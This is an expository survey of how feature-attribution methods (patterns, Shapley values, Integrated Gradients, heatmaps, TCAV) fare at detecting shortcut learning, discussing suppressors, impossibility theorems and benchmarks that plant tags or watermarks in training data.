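Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, proposed reading a linear model through its "pattern" instead of its weights. The pattern is the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

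aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the example every variable averages zero, so the covariance is just the average product over the four rows:

a₁ = (2×1 + 0×1 + 0×(−1) + (−2)×(−1)) / 4 = 1
a₂ = (1×1 + (−1)×1 + 1×(−1) + (−1)×(−1)) / 4 = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), whereas the weights were (1, −1). A weight describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, while the pattern describes how the feature and the output vary together in real data. Computing the pattern therefore requires the data as well as the model.

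Wilming and colleagues turned the idea into a requirement for explanation methods, the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero score on a feature, beyond what chance would produce, always means that the feature is statistically associated with the label:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The implication runs only one way. A method may give an associated feature a score of zero, since the model may not use it.

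The 2021 benchmark tested this on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets. LIME, LRP and SHAP all gave substantial scores to the upper right corner, where nothing depended on the class. When the signal was strong, the pattern separated the class-related pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME reached about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the benchmark defined the correct answer as the set of pixels associated with the class, which is what the pattern estimates, so the pattern's success was nearly guaranteed and is less informative than the other methods' poor results.

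The pattern alone is also a poor way to detect shortcuts, because it would give a high score to a third measurement that correlated with the label even if the model did not use it.

The statistical association property has trouble with features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is +1 exactly when two switches are in different positions. Neither switch alone is associated with the label, so under the property neither may receive a score, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that class information in images may lie in such dependencies. The property makes more sense for a named feature, such as "has a watermark", than for a pixel.

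### Used by the model, associated with the label

Whether the model uses a feature and whether the feature is associated with the label are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | Associated with the label | Not associated with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | Genuine evidence or a shortcut | Usually a suppressor |
| Not used by the model | A cue the model ignores | An irrelevant feature |

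All shortcuts are in the top left cell. An explanation can at best show which row a feature belongs to. To find the column, the analyst has to use the labels to count how often the feature occurs in each class. In the invented horse and car data, the watermark was clearly associated with the label. If it had been equally common on horses and cars, a network whose heatmaps were bright over the watermark might have been using it only to help detect the animal underneath.

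Labelled errors also help distinguish a suppressor from a spurious feature. In the version of the suppressor example with normally distributed noise, even the best model makes some mistakes, but its error rate within each class doesn't depend on x₂. This follows from the formula for the best weights, w ∝ Σ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance of the noise and a = (1, 0) is the signal. Within a class, the covariance of the features with the output is Σw, which is proportional to a, so x₂ is uncorrelated with the output. The odds ratio of an error with and without an optimally weighted suppressor is therefore 1, whereas for the watermark in the first horse classifier it was far higher.

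Subtracting x₂ works only while the noise behaves as it did in training. Suppose new equipment makes the disturbance in x₁ independent of x₂. The accuracy of the model x₁ − x₂ falls from 100% to 75%, and when y is +1, all its errors have x₂ = 1. The odds ratio would make x₂ look like a shortcut, although x₂ is still independent of the label. Dependence on a suppressor can be a real weakness, but balancing the suppressor across the classes won't fix it, because the suppressor is already balanced.

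Labels can't distinguish shortcuts from genuine evidence in the top left cell. For example, a faint shadow might appear on the X-rays of 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. The disease may cause the shadow, or one hospital may treat most of the patients with the disease and have a scanner that leaves shadows. In the second case, the hospital is a confounder, meaning it influences both the feature and the label. The counts, the trained model and its heatmaps could be identical in both cases.

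The errors could be identical too, since a model that relies on a real symptom will also misdiagnose some healthy people who have it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that deciding whether a feature is confounded, causal or a suppressor requires knowing how the data arose. For the shadow, that knowledge might come from a radiologist or from X-rays taken at other hospitals.

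### Shapley values for irrelevant features

Shapley values can also give credit to features that made no difference to a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a classifier with three binary features. If x₁ = 1, the output equals x₂, and if x₁ = 0, it equals x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 whatever the value of x₃, yet x₃ gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

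x₃ gets its credit from the orders in which it is revealed before the switch. The average output is 1/2 before anything is revealed, and it rises to 3/4 if x₃ = 1 comes first, because the switch might still select x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), the switch gets a value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel, even though x₁ and x₂ together guarantee the output and x₂ alone does not.

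Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four such features, treating every input as equally likely. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero value for at least one input, and in 61.7% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) later proved that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

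"Irrelevant" here means that a feature belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees this particular prediction. Such a feature may still be related to the label, and the classifier may use it for other inputs. The switch classifier uses x₃ for half of all inputs, and a Shapley value compares one input with all the others, so 1/8 seems defensible as a description of the classifier, though it is misleading as an explanation of the single prediction. If a network used a watermark only in dark photographs, Shapley values might also highlight it in bright ones. An analyst would then be right to suspect the watermark but would overestimate how many predictions it affected.

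### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a score reveals how the output would respond if the feature changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

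SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes nearby values outside the range of changes the user cares about. Finally, it assumes that, for whatever behaviour the user is asking about, the class of possible models includes every model that behaves that way within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

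Now take any two behaviours within the range, such as "flat" and "rising", and a user who has to tell them apart from the scores for one input. Let sensitivity be the user's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising a flat one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than the user could do by tossing a coin.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). If f rises from 0 to 1 early and is flat around x = 1, the score is 1, even though small changes to x there don't affect the output. If f starts at 0, dips below it and then rises steeply back to 0 at x = 1, the score is 0, even though small changes to x there affect the output a lot.

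Sundararajan and colleagues used the first kind of function to argue for Integrated Gradients, since the feature did raise the output from its baseline value. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the same kind of function as an example of failure. Both judgements are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and a user can't say whether the score is right without first choosing between them.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests changed a single pixel by at most 10% of its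 range, which is very different from removing a watermark.

The theorem also doesn't cover an analyst who compares scores across many labelled inputs. If the baseline is the same photograph without the watermark, completeness ensures that the scores sum to the exact effect of removing the watermark, but the analyst could get that number by running the model twice. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model directly, though they estimate that checking ten pixels for small effects could take about 20,000 runs.

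They also prove that the plain gradient always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. This guarantee is of limited use because a network can be sensitive to parts of an image that contain no signal. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset of images with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative patch in the other, with their positions chosen at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch. A network that has to recognise digits in either half must be sensitive to both, so the gradient also marks where a digit could have been. When the patch was always at the bottom, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, that the gradient can be equally large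 on every block of the input, whether or not the block contains the signal.

A different kind of impossibility arises when two features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof needs only the "Rashomon property", roughly that equally good models can rank the features in opposite orders. Suppose one network relies mainly on the watermark and another, equally accurate, relies mainly on the horse. A faithful ranking would differ between the two networks, so it would not be stable. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold after retraining.

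### True to the model or true to the data

A defender of the usual methods can reply that a score on a suppressor is correct because the model uses x₂. Raising x₂ by 1 while x₁ stays fixed lowers the output by 1. Wilming and colleagues accept that such information may help with debugging, but object that this change can't occur in real data. If the disturbance s increases, x₁ and x₂ both increase, and the output stays the same.

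Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between two versions of Shapley values depends on the purpose. The versions differ in how they fill in features that are not yet revealed. The interventional version fills them in without considering the known features, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the hospital records. The observational version uses only values that are plausible given the known features.

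Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, without using body mass index as an input. The interventional Shapley value of body mass index was zero, while its observational value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features with the highest interventional values lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those with the highest observational values. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they identified more of the 40 with observational values.

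Observational values don't solve the suppressor problem, even though they take correlations into account. In the second row of the suppressor table, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, neither feature alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it, so the observational version gives each half the credit.

Shortcut detection should start with explanations that are true to the model, because a feature the model doesn't use can't be a shortcut. The second invented horse classifier, for example, ignored watermarks. It labeled 50% of all images "horse" but 82% of the watermarked ones, because most of those were horses. Observational values would attribute that difference to the watermark and wrongly suggest that it was a shortcut.

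A feature's association with the label still matters, but the analyst can measure it directly by counting, without building it into the explanation. Wilming and colleagues suggest a similar approach, keeping only the features that both a conventional explanation and a test of association identify. This would remove most suppressors, but it might also remove features that predict the label only in combination with others.

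Observational values may still be useful when the suspected shortcut isn't an input. A network that reads X-rays isn't given the hospital's name, but it may infer the hospital from the pixels. Chen and colleagues note that observational values can expose this indirect dependence on an excluded feature, although simpler checks of correlation can too.

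## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows which features an ordinary network uses, so researchers can't check an explanation against them. They get around this by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial feature, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation method highlights it.

### Making a model depend on the planted feature

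In an early experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by pasting all the birds in their training data onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*). The trained network then told skies from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

One experiment compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that covered the background but not the animal. It used the structural similarity index, which is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a second ideal map, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and those two scored highest. But the second ideal map was weighted by each method's own map of the background alone, so each method was partly compared with itself.

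Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a problem with the ideal maps too. A network trained on the same data could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. The 97% proves that the network could use the background, but it may have used the animal as well, so a map that gives the animal some credit may be accurate.

To make the original features useless, they keep each training label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the artificial feature according to the new label. A two-class model that ignores the artificial feature then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the bird in the picture doesn't help predict the label, so a model that scores 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the artificial feature.

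Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used a different check for text classifiers. They inserted nonsense words that determine the label into copies of real texts, and added these copies to the training data, enlarging it by 20%. They tested two models on texts that all contained the nonsense words. The model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, and a model trained only on the original data got 50%. Nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label, so the first model must have used the nonsense words. It was also nearly as accurate as the second model on ordinary texts, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a classifier that appears to work well.

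A planted feature is probably easier to find than most natural ones. A tag is compact, has sharp edges and sits in a known place, so a researcher can measure how much of the map falls on it. Natural shortcuts can be spread across the whole image, like the noise of a particular scanner, or mixed with the real signal, like a patient's age. They also compete with genuine features, whereas Zhou's procedure leaves the model no other feature to use. There is little reason to trust a method with subtler shortcuts if it misses a planted tag, but finding the tag is only weak evidence that it would find a natural one.

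### Tags, stripes and blur

The most thorough of the early experiments is the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which introduced the spurious score. They planted three features: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays (12,282 for training) sorted into five bone-age categories, knee X-rays (5,778) sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, they paired the planted feature with the pre-puberty class.

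The experiments used five trained networks for each condition, with spurious scores above 0.85 for the "spurious" models and below 0.1 for the "normal" ones. Maps from both kinds of network could then be compared on images with and without the feature. Because the feature was pasted onto images from all classes, many of the images with it were conflicting examples.

They used the structural similarity index for four comparisons:

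- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of a tagged image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious and normal models' maps of the same untagged image. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user to the fault.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A high score is bad, because the sound model looks like the faulty one.
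- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag-only map. A high score is bad here too.

In the table of results for the tag below, the first row for each dataset gives the range for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The second row is for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

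| Data | Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Three gradient methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Bone age | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Three gradient methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Knee | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
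| Dog breeds | Three gradient methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The scores in the first column are less encouraging when compared with those in the last. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of the spurious models scored 0.71 against the tag-only map, while those of the normal models scored 0.76. By this measure, the maps pointed to the tag slightly more when the model was ignoring it. Guided Backpropagation had the best scores for the known signal but also the worst for false alarms. The measure may be part of the problem, since a tag-only map is mostly dark and any map with large dark areas will match much of it.

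The scores for the unknown signal are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of untagged images would not reveal the fault. But they count a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ for three of the four methods. We can't tell whether the shortcut caused the difference without knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are, and the tables don't include that figure. In any case, a practitioner with a single model has no second map to compare.

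The blur was much harder to detect. Scores for the known signal ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets, so the maps failed even on images that contained the blur. This result needs some caution, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the bone-age data. Still, heatmaps could plausibly struggle with a blurred background, because even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show the user what was wrong with it.

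Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations based on concepts and on training examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious model's scores from the normal model's. They also tried a method that uses image segments as concepts, so that nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. This method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined.

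Ranking training examples by influence could reveal the shortcut, because when a test image contained the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images for the spurious model contained it too. But a common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image, and the spurious models did better on this check than the normal ones. A user who relied on it would have gained confidence in the faulty model.

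### Images without the planted feature

All three kinds of explanation are weak when none of the inspected images contains the shortcut, for similar reasons. An attribution map divides credit among the pixels of one image, so it cannot highlight a tag that is missing from that image. TCAV tests only the concepts it is given. For an untagged hand X-ray, example-based explanations will tend to retrieve similar-looking hands, with nothing to draw attention to tags.

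A model that uses the tag to recognise the pre-puberty class will tend to misclassify pre-puberty hands without one. The labelled errors can therefore show which class is affected but not why, because the misclassified images don't contain the tag.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows, using data with a planted red patch. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the patch because the photograph didn't contain it. The paper's method finds the training images that most influenced the prediction and maps which of their pixels mattered. The most influential image was a sheep with the patch, and the map highlighted the patch. This is only one example, but it suggests that the method is a sensible way to investigate an error when the misclassified image shows nothing unusual.

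The absence of a feature can also be evidence. If only one class has a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for the other class, and an accurate map should highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area where a feature could appear, in every image. They found that the maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Methods like LIME cover parts of the image, which can hide a watermark but can't create one.

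A small recent test was more successful. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a network trained on 300 photographs of cats and 300 of cars. Every car photograph had a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner. A second network learned from the same photographs without the squares.

| Network | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square |
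|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with squares on cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The test then recorded how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the 5 × 5 area:

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | With square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares on cars | With square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares on cars | Without square | 56% | 92% |

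There were no false alarms, and Grad-CAM usually highlighted the right corner even when it was empty. A bright spot over an empty corner would look odd to someone who had never heard of the square, and might lead them to the cause. This goes against the pessimistic conclusion of 2022, but the conditions were about as easy as possible. The network was tiny, the square was always in the same place, and the score used only the brightest point. A tag that moved from image to image would leave no fixed corner to highlight.

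### A dispute over the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo's measures can't separate good explanations from bad ones. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps for models that classify simple shapes, with a stripe as the planted feature. The "ideal" heatmaps highlighted the stripe, or the place where it belonged, whenever the model relied on it, and highlighted the shape otherwise. The "random" heatmaps were pure noise.

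| Heatmaps | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Cardozo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

On Adebayo's measures, random heatmaps score almost as well as ideal ones. Even the ideal heatmaps have unknown-signal and false-alarm scores close to 1, which would count as failure. This is a serious objection, but it may not fully apply to the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images scored below 0.001 on their version of the similarity index, so the 0.965 for random heatmaps must depend on how Cardozo and colleagues set up the comparison. At the least, similarity scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

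Cardozo instead tests whether a second classifier can tell from an explanation if the model behind it relies on the shortcut. For each planted feature, they train 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They train the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and test it on explanations from the other 30. The score is its test accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

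The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were perfect for its task, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. The divergence is 0 if the explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Since real classifiers fell short of perfection, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy also has the same meaning for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, which Adebayo's measures do not.

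Real explanation methods scored well above chance. On one set of simple shapes, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise added to the whole image, and influential training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89. On a second set, the heatmaps scored 0.99 to 1.00. They scored nearly as high on images from the second set that had no planted feature and came from a class unconnected with it, where a person would see nothing unusual.

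So heatmaps can contain traces of a shortcut that people don't notice, but it is less clear that an analyst can use those traces. The second classifier was trained using 140 models, half of which had the shortcut it was trained to detect, whereas an analyst has one model and doesn't know what the shortcut is. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut.

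### Which methods find planted features

Zhou and colleagues applied their procedure to photographs of easily confused bird species. They planted five kinds of change (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark) and trained 100 networks, 70 of which reached 95% accuracy. Those 70 had to rely almost entirely on the planted change, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered area. SHAP did best of five methods, with an average of 69% of its attribution in that area. But the altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have put about 40% there.

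SHAP was also better at finding larger watermarks, but people need the most help with shortcuts that are hard to see. Visibility made no consistent difference for the other features and methods.

Zhou and colleagues then varied r to make the birds informative again. For a perfect classifier, the rules behind the Shapley value require the planted feature to receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 0.7 if 80% of the labels are kept (r = 0.8). SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Its scores for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other features showed no such trend.

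The results were more favourable in chest X-rays. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and planted either a tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They used only test images where adding the feature reversed the prediction, up to 100 per evaluation. This precaution is useful because it establishes that the classifier relied on the feature for each image, instead of establishing this only for the model as a whole.

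The first measure is the share of the planted feature's pixels that are among the top 10% of the map. The second is how much the map changes when the feature is added. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. Attri-Net is a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on the maps, so it needs no separate explanation method. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches and a small tag fits inside one. In the example images with lines, only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could recognise.

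Guided Backpropagation highlighted the planted feature about equally whether or not the training data had contained it. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, since they expect a score of zero for a model that never saw the feature in training. That standard is strange for these images because adding the feature had reversed the prediction in all of them, so even the model trained without it was responding to it.

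Bastings and colleagues found large differences between methods for text. They tried three types of shortcut: a single word, a word that counts only when another is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The score is the share of the shortcut's words that appear at the top of the ranking, so for a pair it is the share found in the top two places. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary with the same title, give the scores for the ordered pair in BERT, a widely used language model, trained on film reviews:

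| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.31 |

The simplest method performed best, although earlier work had considered it inferior. Its scores have no sign, so they identify the words but not the class those words support. The other methods found single words easily but had more trouble with pairs. Filippova and Ebert add that a method that works for one model may not work for another, and that text length and technical settings also affect the results.

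These studies don't justify choosing one explanation method as the best. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a separate model that must use the kind of feature you are worried about, and checking that your explanation method finds it before you examine the real model. This is sound advice, but the check covers only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought of.

### Wrong labels

Comparing explanations with labels assumes that the labels are right. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "bird", a correct prediction will look like an error, and the analyst may search for a shortcut that doesn't exist. It would help if the heatmap of such an image looked unusual.

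In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in their dataset of bird and dog images. For each affected image, they compared the explanation maps from a model trained with the wrong label and a model trained with the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tested, so the maps gave little sign of the mistake.

Similar heatmaps may be accurate, because a network can be trained on some wrong labels without changing how it processes the images. Either way, an analyst should look at the misclassified images and correct the labels before comparing heatmaps.

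### Object masks and other recent tests

Many practitioners test for shortcuts without planting a feature. They measure how much of the attribution falls inside an outline of the object, called a mask. If much of the attribution falls on the background, they suspect a spurious correlation.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. In three of their six datasets, each sign stood in its likely surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning. In the other three, the surroundings were random. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset and calculated the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign.

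The share was usually lower when the background was informative, as the assumption predicts, but with SHAP the drop was never more than 0.026. Other differences had larger effects. ResNet-50 scored about 0.74 on the random-background data and a small ConvNeXt network about 0.64. Networks trained on signs of a single shape scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than networks trained on all shapes. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to look at the edge of a sign, and at what lies beyond it, to recognise its shape. (The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, which may have contributed.)

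The share of attribution that fell on the sign also depended on the explanation method. For one ConvNeXt network, it was 66% with SHAP and 55% with Grad-CAM, while for a ResNet-50 trained on the same data it was 74% and 92%. No fixed threshold could separate healthy from unhealthy models under these conditions.

Networks trained with informative backgrounds lost at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds became random. When the backgrounds stayed informative, these networks did slightly better than networks trained with random backgrounds. The experiment shows that attention to the background can be harmless, but it doesn't test how well masks would expose a shortcut that does serious damage.

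A mask is a better standard when the background doesn't predict the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with the same range of backgrounds for every class. The networks reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, and the paper counts any attribution outside the shape as an error. This is reasonable for finding false alarms but perhaps a little too strict, because a network might use the background to separate the shape from the clutter. The background would then be a suppressor, and attribution to it would be accurate.

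Another recent test, *Hide and Seek* (2026), uses no outlines. It plants a shortcut at four rates and checks whether the scores of real concepts fall as the model relies on them less. It uses the model's accuracy on images without the shortcut as a sign of that reliance, so a good method's scores should correlate positively with that accuracy. On a dataset of faces, the correlation was −0.84 for one version of PCBM, a method that imitates the classifier with a simpler model built on named concepts. The method gave the real concepts its highest scores when the shortcut was present at the full rate and accuracy on images without it had collapsed, so an analyst would have concluded that the model was relying on the right features when it had almost stopped using them.

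## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

A heatmap that is bright over a watermark isn't enough to show that the classifier relies on the watermark. A watermark has sharp edges and stands out from the picture around it, so it might be bright on any classifier's heatmap. An analyst therefore needs a baseline. One way to get it is to train a reference model on data in which the watermark is equally common in every class, then compare the two models' heatmaps for the same photograph.

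*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) used this kind of comparison to evaluate explanation methods. Its "model contrast score" is the attribution an object receives in one model minus the attribution it receives in another. For example, the first model might be trained to recognise dogs, and the second trained on data in which dogs appear in every class and so don't help to tell the classes apart. A good method should give the dog a higher attribution in the first model. Checking only that the dog scores low in the second isn't enough, because a method that gave every feature a score of zero would pass.

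### One watermark, three training sets

Clark and colleagues measured how much an explanation map depends on the model, partly to challenge a well-known 2019 finding about a watermark in photographs of horses. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the "confounded" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark across the top. In the "balanced" version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random initializations.

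The table shows the average AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

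The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on images of cats and dogs, which shows that they used it as a shortcut. The balanced networks performed equally well on every test set. An explanation method that can find shortcuts should therefore produce noticeably different maps for the two kinds of network.

Clark and colleagues made maps with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP), Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and two variants of LRP. They dropped the signs of the scores and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

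RIW = (average score of the watermark's pixels) ÷ (average score of all pixels)

They did this for every test photograph with the watermark and again without it. These are the averages for cats with the watermark, which are conflicting examples for the confounded networks:

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
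| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

An analyst who saw only the first column would correctly suspect the watermark. But the same analyst would also suspect it in the balanced networks, and most of all in the networks trained without watermarks. Without the watermark, the ratio was between about 1.0 and 1.25 for every method and kind of network.

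Across all three kinds of network, whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. So the brightness of the watermark area in the heatmap depended mostly on whether the photograph had a watermark, which is visible in the photograph itself.

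Clark and colleagues considered other explanations for the watermark's high scores. If the scores reflected information about the class, the confounded networks should also have given high scores to the empty spot at the top of unmarked photographs, because a missing watermark suggests a cat. But with Integrated Gradients the ratio there was only 1.11, compared with 1.03 for the balanced networks. If the balanced networks were using the watermark as a suppressor, they should have scored it higher than networks trained without watermarks did, but they scored it lower. Novelty might explain the high scores in the last column but not those in the other two. The remaining explanation is salience, meaning that the watermark scored highly because it is bright and has sharp edges.

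### Edges, brightness and pixel values

The edge filter in the last row is a Laplace filter. It adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so the result is large wherever brightness changes abruptly. The filter doesn't use the network or any information about cats and dogs, yet it gave the watermark about as much weight as most of the explanation methods did. Even the raw pixel values, treated as an explanation, gave a ratio of 1.40.

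To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But for every kind of network, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked areas more importance.

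This reversal happens partly because Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero tends to give low scores to pixels with low values. It's still a serious problem for anyone reading the map, because whether the watermark stood out depended on how the image was stored.

A second experiment used a feature with no edges. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data and 0.64 on balanced data, so this shortcut reduced performance more than the watermark did. Yet with four of the five methods, the share of importance that fell on the lightness channel again depended mainly on the test picture. It was higher for bright pictures than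 for dark ones, whatever the network had learned.

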